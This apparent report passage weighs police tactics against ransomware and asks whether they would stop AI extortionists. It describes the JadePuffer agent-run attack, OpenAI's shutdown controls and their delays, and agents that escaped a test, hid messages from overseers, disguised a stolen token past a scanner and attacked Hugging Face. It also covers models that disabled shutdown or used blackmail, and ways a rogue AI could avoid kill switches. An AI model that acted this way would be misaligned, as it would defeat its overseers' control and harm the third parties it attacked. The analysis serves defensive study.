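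Meurs and colleagues concluded in 2024 that displacement was limited, but they looked only at rebranding and at groups that carried on under the same name, so their method could not detect an affiliate who left LockBit for Qilin. Their list of rebrandings also suggests that displacement can last for years. They list Akira among the successors of Conti, which closed in 2022, and Akira was still one of the most active groups in Coveware's cases four years later.

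Ransom payments did not shift to other groups as completely as affiliates did. If other groups had gained all the revenue that LockBit and BlackCat lost, total payments would have stayed level in 2024, but they fell by more than a quarter. Some affiliates may have earned less with their new groups, or victims may have become less willing to pay any group.

### Police, backups and refusal

The timing of the fall in payments is consistent with enforcement being a cause, since police took over LockBit's site in February 2024 and BlackCat closed the next month. But LockBit's losses explain only part of the fall. The group had been collecting about $10 million a month. If its income was 79 per cent lower for the ten months after the takedown, it lost about $80 million, less than a quarter of the roughly $360 million fall in total payments that year. BlackCat's closure presumably accounts for some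 of the rest.

Better backups are another plausible cause of the fall in payments, since nearly half of victims could restore their systems by 2024. But backups alone don't explain the pattern. The Unit 42 figures cited by Sadayappan and colleagues show that recovery was already improving in 2023, when 28 per cent of victims restored their systems. Payments still peaked that year, despite the police operation against Hive.

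Comparing groups can help separate these causes. Better backups should reduce every group's income, while an operation against one group should hurt that group most. LockBit's income fell by 79 per cent, far more than the general fall, which suggests that the police and the sanctions seriously damaged LockBit. The comparison is weaker evidence that they reduced the total income of ransomware groups, because some of LockBit's affiliates moved to its competitors.

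Backups also can't explain why fewer victims pay to keep stolen data private, since restoring files doesn't stop anyone from publishing them. Police may have had more influence on this decision. Before Operation Cronos, many lawyers and incident responders advised victims to pay LockBit because they assumed it had a financial reason to delete the data. Police then found data from victims who had paid on the seized servers, and Coveware now uses the case to argue against such advice. Repeated thefts from the same business software suppliers have also discouraged payment, because companies see their data stolen again whether or not somebody pays.

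Coveware credits police, companies' defenders and legal advisers for the decline in its clients' payment rate. The available data don't show how much each contributed. Enforcement probably caused a substantial part of the fall in payments in 2024, but payments stayed level in 2025 although police operations continued. Improved recovery and growing distrust of criminals' promises therefore probably matter more to the continuing decline in the share of victims who pay.

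## Could police reach an AI extortionist's servers and money?

In July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig described an extortion attack in which an AI agent did the technical work. An AI agent is a program that lets an AI model run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. Sysdig named the attacker JadePuffer and called the attack the first documented case of a language model running a whole ransomware operation. A person was still behind it, so police could have pursued JadePuffer much as they pursue other ransomware criminals. An agent that nobody directs would be harder to stop, and how much harder depends mostly on whose computers its model runs on.

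### The JadePuffer attack

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) gives Sysdig's account of the attack. The agent got into a server through a known software flaw, searched it for passwords and then attacked its real target, a separate database server. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note with a Bitcoin address and an email address. It then deleted whole databases. The agent claimed in its code that it had already copied the data to another server, but Clark found no evidence of this.

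Clark had several reasons to think a model was in control. The agent filled throwaway code with explanations of what each step was for, which human attackers rarely do. When a login failed, it worked out the cause and sent a 15-line correction 31 seconds later. It also responded to text on the target system in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text.

Some early coverage, including Constantin's *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (2026), reported that no human had directed the attack. According to HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*, Clark then clarified that a person had set up the operation, chosen the victim and supplied both the control server and the server for stolen data. The Ukrainian news report *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини* (Internetua, 2026) adds that somebody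 had obtained the database password in an earlier break-in and passed it to the operation.

Investigators would therefore have had several things to go after:

| Target | What police might have gained | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Control server | Traces of the person who rented it, and perhaps records of the agent's session | The person could rent another |
| Server for stolen data, at the hosting company InterServer | The customer's payment details and any copied files | The victim's data may never have reached it |
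| Proton Mail account | Login records | They may not identify the owner |
| Bitcoin address | A public record of payments | The address may belong to a stranger |
| Account with a model provider | Payment details and a log of the agent's requests | There may have been no such account |
| The person | An arrest | The person may live in a safe haven |

The FBI's method against Hive would probably have failed, however, because there was no store of decryption keys to copy. The agent generated a random key, displayed it once and, according to Clark, never saved it or sent it anywhere. Even a victim who paid could not have recovered the records. The key may still have appeared in a record of the agent's session, because the agent read the output of its commands to correct its mistakes. Investigators who obtained such a record would have had good reason to search it.

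The Bitcoin address is also doubtful. It is a standard example in Bitcoin's developer documentation, so the model may have seen it many times in training and reproduced it by mistake. But the address works and has received about 46 bitcoins, and its owner immediately transfers every deposit out. Clark could not tell whether the owner was JadePuffer or a stranger who collects whatever people send there. An investigator who treated every payment to this address as a ransom might accuse the wrong person.

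Sysdig could not identify the model either. The agent had stolen access keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini, but Clark explained that these were part of the loot and did not show which model was making the decisions. A Microsoft researcher suspected that the model had no safety training and was open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it. Sysdig neither confirmed this nor ruled it out. The answer would matter to police because a company hosting the model could have cut the agent off during the attack.

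The same researcher warned that attackers might run thousands or tens of thousands of such campaigns at once, limited mainly by their budgets. This warning seems premature if a person still has to choose each victim, rent the servers and find a password. In early July, Clark had seen no other victims of a similar operation, though he expected some. Two weeks later, Mascellino (2026) reported a second JadePuffer campaign with new ransomware in *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*.

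### Who could cut off an AI extortionist

JadePuffer's operator used an agent as a tool. An AI extortionist with no human operator might use a hosted model, which runs on a company's computers and receives requests over the internet. Or it might run its own copy of a model on machines it controls.

| | Criminal using an agent | Undirected agent on a hosted model | AI running its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
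| Servers | Those the criminal rents or hacks | The provider's computers, plus a machine for the agent's program | Machines with enough memory for the whole model |
| Decryption keys and wallet keys | With the criminal or the agent | On the agent's machine | On any of the AI's machines, perhaps in several copies |
| Accounts | Hosting, email and perhaps a model provider | A model provider and a hosting company | Hosting companies or other sellers of computing |
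| Suppliers | The same as for other affiliates, such as access brokers and launderers | Mainly the model provider | Owners of suitable chips, electricity and internet companies |
| Who could cut it off | Police, hosting companies and any model provider | The model provider | Sellers of computing, or police who find the machines |

Undirected AI agents have already broken into other organisations, though not to extort them. In July 2026 OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed them to target it. The agents used an internal service for software packages to leave files for each other and to reach the internet. Because they ran on OpenAI's computers, the company could stop them without finding a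 hidden server.

Police would face a legal problem if nobody directed the agent. Extortion normally requires intent, and courts have no settled way of deciding whether an AI intended something. American prosecutors can ask a court to order the forfeiture of property without charging its owner, but they still have to connect the property to a crime. They might argue that the person who started the agent was responsible, especially if that person knew it could break into computers. A hosting company can close an account for breaking its terms of service without having to show who was responsible for a crime.

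### Switching off a hosted model

An agent that uses a hosted model depends on the provider at every step. Its program sends the model a description of what has happened so far, and the model sends back the next command. If the provider cuts off access, the agent stops, wherever its program is running. Police who cannot locate a server behind Tor could still stop the agent with the provider's help. The provider may also have payment details and a log of requests, much as a custodial exchange has records of its customers.

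OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company controls its most advanced models. For research jobs, such as training and testing, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. One central system tracks all of these jobs, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*.

*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a monitoring program that checks the model's reasoning and actions. If the program finds a serious problem, it sends the job's number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and blocks the request if it does not. The delay can reach 35 seconds because earlier permissions are stored temporarily. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the software blocks every request until the system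 is working again.

Deciding to stop a job can take much longer than stopping it. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after the check began, so the agent may have kept going for up to 2 hours and 48 minutes. Even the 35-second stop mentioned in the headline would give an agent some time to act, since JadePuffer's agent repaired a failed login in 31 seconds.

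The 35-second figure does not apply to customers' agents. OpenAI says its public service has separate arrangements for taking models offline and handling emergencies. OpenAI also uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for misuse across several accounts. With a customer's agent, finding the right account may be the hardest part. A victim's records show the machine that attacked it, but not the account that machine used to reach the model. Unless police seize the machine, the provider may have to search its customers' requests for signs of the attack.

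OpenAI can't use Control Room on a copy of a model that runs elsewhere, because the shutdown relies on OpenAI's own computers checking whether each job has permission. Somebody who steals a model or downloads an open-weight one can run it on computers that don't make this check. The developer of an open-weight model can remove it from a website, but people will still have the copies they already downloaded. An agent's program may also be able to use more than one model, so losing one provider might only interrupt it.

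US lawmakers have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require AI companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) links the bill to recent break-ins by AI systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The law would make shutdown depend less on each company's precautions, but a company could not suspend a copy of its model on somebody else's machine.

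### Finding an AI's own machines

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, considered what would happen if an AI obtained a copy of its own model, earned money and spent it on running more copies. METR concluded that authorities would find it impractical to shut down an AI that had spread across many hidden clusters of computers.

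The argument depends on the clusters staying separate. If each one has its own accounts, money and security, police who find one learn little about the others. Governments have rarely eliminated hacker networks completely, even with a lot of effort. LockBit, for example, was still attacking companies more than two years after police from several countries took over its site.

However, police may be able to link copies of the same model, because the copies would tend to choose similar suppliers and make similar mistakes. What police learned from one cluster might help them find the rest. JadePuffer's agent left long explanations in its code, and investigators could look for the same style elsewhere. Human criminals differ more from each other, though they also give themselves away by reusing passwords and nicknames.

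Hardware is another constraint. If a capable model has a trillion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and each takes up one byte, the parameters alone need about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. The AI would then need a server with eight data-centre chips of 141 gigabytes each. Such a server can draw about 10 kilowatts, roughly the average draw of eight American homes. One server would hardly stand out in an electricity company's records, but a thousand would draw 10 megawatts, as much as a small data centre.

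Hardware therefore limits how much a hidden AI could grow more than whether it could exist. This limit offers little protection against extortion, because a single server can run many agents at once and an attack like JadePuffer's needs only one agent. But people and companies would still own most AI chips, and once they knew about the AI, they would probably be more careful about whom they sold or rented chips to. The AI would then struggle to replace machines that broke down or that police seized. It might survive for years without becoming much more dangerous.

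A machine seized from an AI extortionist could be more useful to police than a human criminal's laptop. A person can memorise a password or hide a piece of paper, but an AI has to keep its passwords, decryption keys and wallet keys on some machine it can reach. However, several copies of the AI might have the same keys, and any of them could move the money as soon as one machine went offline. Police would do better to copy the keys secretly, as a foreign intelligence service did with REvil's, and then act on the same day against all the machines they had found.

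80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a later METR study of whether AI models could start unauthorised copies inside the companies that develop them. Such a copy would not have to buy chips or electricity, and its developer could switch it off only after noticing it.

The American research institute RAND published two relevant studies in 2025. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, by Michael Vermeer, considers three responses to an AI that has already spread around the world: setting off nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to damage electronics, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computers. Vermeer doubts that these would work. No government would use the first two against an extortionist, because they would do far more harm than any ransom.

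RAND's other study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, is closer to police work and recommends that governments and AI companies prepare ways to detect an incident, alert the right people and contain the AI. Preparation matters more against an AI that can copy itself, because any delay may leave more machines to find. An AI extortionist could rent servers in several countries in three weeks, about as long as the FBI held back the Kaseya decryption key.

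### An AI with its own wallet

An AI could hold cryptocurrency without a bank account. Banks normally ask new customers for proof of identity, but a wallet needs only a private key, which any computer can generate. 日本時事新聞 mentions a case in which an OpenAI model in training, without permission, used cryptocurrency meant for testing. This is far from laundering a ransom, but it suggests that an agent with access to a wallet may not need a person to approve each payment.

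An AI's main expense would be computing, and some hosting companies take cryptocurrency. Unlike human criminals, an AI that paid these companies directly might never need an exchange. That would make the controls Marino and Juels emphasise, at the points where people turn coins into ordinary money, much less useful. Police could still seize its bitcoins if they copied the private key, and an issuer could freeze its stablecoins.

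The companies that sell computing would become the more important point of control. If a data-centre chip rents for $3 an hour, a server with eight of them would cost about $17,000 a month. A single ransom of $150,000, the median that Coveware reported for the second quarter of 2026, could then keep an AI running on that server for almost nine months.

Police would have more time to stop this spending than they had with AudiA6, which held customers' money for only about an hour. A computing company provides its service hour by hour, even if the customer has paid in advance. If police identify the customer after one month, the company can still cancel the remaining eight months.

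This works only if the company knows what its customers are doing or responds when police ask. In its policy proposal, OpenAI recommends that governments require model developers, services that host and run AI models, organisations that offer AI to the public, and users to secure the systems they control. A company that only rents out machines may not count as running a model, even if its customer is an AI. Securing a system is also different from checking who is paying for it. Rules against AI extortionists would probably need to cover machine rental and require some proof of identity for large orders.

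Some sellers would ignore such rules, as bulletproof hosts and exchanges like Garantex have. But unlike an ordinary bulletproof host, which can run on cheap servers, a host for large AI models needs expensive chips that only a few companies make. Governments could ask those companies to stop supplying sellers who ignore the rules. There would probably be fewer uncooperative sellers than uncooperative exchanges, although they might charge enough to make the risk worthwhile. An AI could also pay a person to rent the machines in their own name, but police could then arrest that person.

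## Which tactics depend on human weaknesses

Many operations against ransomware groups worked partly because the criminals were frightened, greedy or careless. An AI extortionist might lack these weaknesses or have different ones.

### Traits that operations have exploited

Fear of prison was probably the main reason REvil ended. One police officer told Meurs and colleagues that not knowing how much the police know also deters criminals. The police used this uncertainty against LockBit. They sent affiliates messages claiming to have each recipient's internet address, wallet details, chats and identity, according to *How Law Enforcement's Ransomware Strategies Are Evolving* (Owenson, 2024). They also exploited distrust between partners by hinting that LockBitSupp had talked to the police.

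Governments appeal to greed when they offer millions of dollars for information about a group's leaders. Greed can also break up a group without government help, as when BlackCat's operators kept an affiliate's share of a ransom. LockBitSupp was also vain. Phipps and Nurse report that he paid people to get tattoos of LockBit's logo. The police mocked his taste for publicity with a countdown to his unmasking. He later blamed the takedown on carelessness, saying he had grown lazy over the years. Other suspects escaped arrest until they travelled abroad.

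### The Conti leaks

A political quarrel did the most visible damage to Conti. *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group* (Check Point Research, 2022) reports that the group had attacked at least 700 large companies since 2020. In July 2021 a manager called Mango told Conti's leader, Stern, that the group had 87 salaried employees and was hiring more, according to Krebs on Security (2022). Conti had a personnel department and an "employee of the month", who earned a bonus of half his salary. It had also dismissed many people after earlier security breaches, so its managers knew that insiders could harm it.

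On 21 February 2022, before the leaks began, Conti told staff in an internal announcement that the boss had apparently gone into hiding because of outside attention, according to The Intercept (2022). The group could not pay everyone and asked staff to take two or three months off.

Russia invaded Ukraine three days later, and on 25 February Conti declared its "full support" for the Russian government. This was reckless for a group that worked with Ukrainians as well as Russians. Conti soon claimed that it supported no government, but the retraction came too late. SecurityWeek reported that LockBit refused to take sides, saying it had members from Ukraine, the United States and many other countries.

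On 27 February a Twitter account called ContiLeaks began publishing Conti's internal messages. It released nearly 400 files of chats going back to January 2021, as well as source code. People disagreed about whether the leaker was a Ukrainian researcher or a member of Conti. The best evidence is Lyngaas's CNN interview with a Ukrainian researcher, identified by the pseudonym Danylo, in *‘I can fight with a keyboard’*. Lyngaas confirmed that Danylo had access to the account.

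Danylo said he first got into the group's systems in 2016 and quietly passed information to European police for years. He decided to publish it when he read Conti's statement, after a Russian airstrike had landed near a relative's home. The war therefore led him to oppose the group openly, but he was probably never a member.

Danylo said an FBI agent asked him to stop. The FBI declined to comment, but an unnamed American law enforcement official called the leak "reckless" and said that working with the police could have done more lasting damage. John Fokker, a former Dutch police investigator, thought the leak had probably given police enough information to charge important members. The official and Fokker may both be right. Danylo warned Conti that someone was watching, but a month later he said he could still get into some of its computers.

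Conti quickly repaired the technical damage. On 2 March a member reported that he had deleted servers and wiped discs, according to Synack's *Inside the Conti leaks rattling the cybercrime underground*. The group was operating normally again by 9 March, according to Rapid7's *Conti Ransomware Group Internal Chats Leaked Over Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022). Replacing servers was easier than replacing members' identities. Another Twitter account published names, photographs and identity documents of people in the chats. ITPro reports that an anonymous leaker called GangExposed later claimed to have identified Stern.

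In April Conti attacked public bodies in Costa Rica and demanded $10 million, then $20 million. It received nothing and closed the brand in May. Phipps and Nurse argue that the brand could no longer bring in large ransoms. The leaks probably contributed, but they can't explain why Conti had run out of money for wages before they began. Many of its members carried on under other names.

### Capability or state of mind

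Meurs and colleagues classify police measures by how they change a criminal's calculations. Arrests and sanctions raise the risk, cryptocurrency freezes and decryptors reduce the reward, and leak-site takedowns increase the effort. For an AI, it is more useful to distinguish measures that remove a capability from measures that try to change its thinking. The verdicts below apply to an AI that no person directs.

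| Tactic | What it mainly affects | Likely value against an AI extortionist |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing servers and leak sites | Capability | High for machines police can find, but copies elsewhere could continue |
| Taking over a Tor address | Capability, fear | Brief, because the AI could publish a new address and might not be scared into quitting |
| Copying decryption keys | Capability | High if the AI keeps the keys, but none against data theft alone |
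| Taking coins with a private key | Capability | High if police act before another copy of the AI moves the money |
| Freezing coins | Capability | High at cooperative exchanges and for many stablecoins, but none for bitcoin in a personal wallet |
| Closing launderers | Capability | Lower than against people, because an AI could pay for computing directly in cryptocurrency |
| Disrupting suppliers | Capability | High for sellers of computing, lower for access brokers if the AI can break in by itself |
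| Switching off a hosted model | Capability | Very high, but none if the AI runs its own copy |
| Publishing a group's secrets | Trust | Low against the AI, but victims might stop believing its promises |
| Naming and charging operators | Fear, reputation | Only against people who help the AI |
| Sanctions | Greed, victims' willingness to pay | Moderate if victims can recognise the AI's wallets |
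| Rewards for information | Greed | Only if people know something about the AI |
| Arrest and extradition | Capability, fear | Can remove human helpers, but not the AI |
| Warnings and mocking videos | Fear, trust | Probably none |

Sanctions and published secrets keep some value against an AI extortionist because it still depends on its victims' willingness to pay. If a company learns that the AI has sold supposedly deleted data, it has good reason not to pay, whether or not the AI cares about its reputation.

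### The case for relying on seizure and disconnection

Prison frightens people because it takes years from their only life. An AI loses much less when someone shuts down one copy, as long as other copies keep pursuing the same goal. The copies would not need wages, so they could keep working through a shortage of money like the one that led Conti to send its staff home. Police could not arrest them on holiday, and they would not quarrel over national loyalties. If threats and shame can't influence such a system, police can only take away its machines, keys and money.

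The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports much of this argument. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts of the OpenAI agents involved. In a test called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a program using one particular flaw. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks can't be solved this way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave each other messages as folder names in a shared store of software packages.

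About 1,200 agents used this unsanctioned message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Most seem to have been looking for information about how the test was scored. They worked together without pay or contracts, and METR did not notice any of them trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

Some agents accepted the risk of ending their own runs. One agreed to go ahead with a dangerous experiment after another agent told it to do so if it would accept "permadeath". A second agent, KAM1196A, had promised to do a similar experiment but tried to put it off for two hours, writing that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget. It apparently gave in after another agent told it to keep its promise.

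These agents may have been less selfless than they sound, because many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing the test and had little to lose. An AI extortionist in the same position would be hard to deter, but one that still expected to succeed might be more cautious.

Informers would also have been scarce. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. But METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them alerted anyone.

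### The case that an AI has weaknesses of its own

Copies of the same model tend to share faults, so a trick that fools one could fool hundreds at once. An AI may also depend on people it has hired or deceived, and it has goals, so anyone who can frustrate them has some influence over it.

After reading a paper about the test, the agents on the message board wrongly concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained the secret codes that counted as proof of success. They had worked out how to produce the codes within hours, and because OpenAI was not running this check, they could have submitted them and passed. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to fake their records or find out more about the scorer. Investigators might deliberately mislead an AI in a similar way, but this could backfire, because the agents' false belief led them to attack another company.

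The agents also struggled to trust one another, because any of them could post under any name. On the morning of 13 July, one admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. Others then began signing messages with private keys to prove who sent them, and within about an hour an agent had checked the first signatures. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published keys for checking signatures.

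The claim that an AI does not need to trust its partners is too strong. Police with access to such a board could have posted false orders for more than four days, until the first signed message appeared. At least one agent later acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature. Still, the agents fixed their security faster than LockBit did after its takedown.

An AI that relied on people would also be exposed to the tactics that work on people. The agent in the JadePuffer attack needed someone to choose the victim and supply servers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found login credentials left exposed on the internet, and a few got permission to use private datasets by requesting it. Someone who knowingly rents machines for an AI might inform on it for a reward or a shorter sentence. A person the AI has deceived may help willingly once the police explain what is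 happening.

Disconnecting these agents worked, but not always for long. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the package store, which erased an earlier message board, but two days later newly launched agents had built another. On 13 July Hugging Face cut off the agents still inside its systems. One of them concluded that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. However, a large share of the agents had already stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, so Hugging Face was only partly responsible for ending the attack.

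This evidence is unusually detailed but has limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left most of the reading to AI agents, which made errors. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a single research model. The attacking agents were trying to pass a test, and nobody threatened to punish them if they attacked.

### Can the threat of shutdown deter an AI?

One agent on the message board considered tampering with a program that it expected the scorer to use. It put the possible benefit at under 5 per cent and the risk of failing its task at more than 10 per cent, so it dropped the plan and removed its code minutes before submitting. This suggests that police could discourage some AI extortionists by making extortion unprofitable, even if the AIs did not fear punishment. For example, an AI that wanted money to buy computing might try something else if victims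 stopped paying.

Experiments that threaten models with shutdown are harder to interpret. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (September 2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish gave models simple tasks on a computer that was due to shut down before they finished. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown program despite instructions not to interfere. In some versions of the experiment, this happened up to 97 per cent of the time.

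The wording of the instructions made a large difference. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had studied an earlier version of this experiment in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (July 2025). The models stopped resisting shutdown once the instructions made clear that allowing it was more important than finishing the task, so they may have been trying to complete their work rather than to survive.

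Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), which tested 16 models in fictional companies, describes behaviour closer to extortion. In one scenario, the model could read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. In a further experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 55 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, but in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested.

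None of these three studies shows whether threats can deter an AI. A threat deters only if the target expects to be punished for misbehaving and left alone otherwise. The models in these experiments were going to be shut down unless they interfered, so behaving well would not have prevented it. A better experiment would tell some agents that extortion leads to shutdown, tell others nothing, and compare how often each group attempted extortion. Even then, agents that recognised the test might behave differently elsewhere. Models released since 2025 may also respond differently.

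Governments would also need to communicate with the AI and know what it wanted. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND in which officials and analysts played presidential advisers. They faced AI agents that had spread around the world and did not communicate. The players said they needed to understand the AI's motives before they could communicate with it. In all four exercises they also looked for ways to shut down particular machines, but they thought the US government was poorly equipped to do this.

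### Could pressure provoke harm?

Phipps and Nurse found that Conti, LockBit and BlackCat all retaliated against people who acted against them. If a victim published its negotiations with Conti, the group would leak that victim's data, even if the victim had paid, and might leak another victim's data too. BlackCat responded to the FBI's operation by allowing attacks on hospitals. Both BlackCat and Conti also carried out a major attack shortly before closing, when they had little reputation left to protect.

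An AI might cause similar harm without wanting revenge. In Anthropic's experiment, the model used blackmail to try to prevent its own shutdown. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often looked for ways around security measures. When a scanner rejected files containing a stolen login token, for instance, one agent planned to disguise the token. A partial block might therefore push an AI extortionist towards methods that are harder to detect.

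The police countdown worked on LockBit partly because it gave the group's members time to worry. An AI could use the same warning to copy itself, move its cryptocurrency or publish its victims' data. Police would therefore have good reason to act without warning, even though the AI could attack more victims while they prepared.
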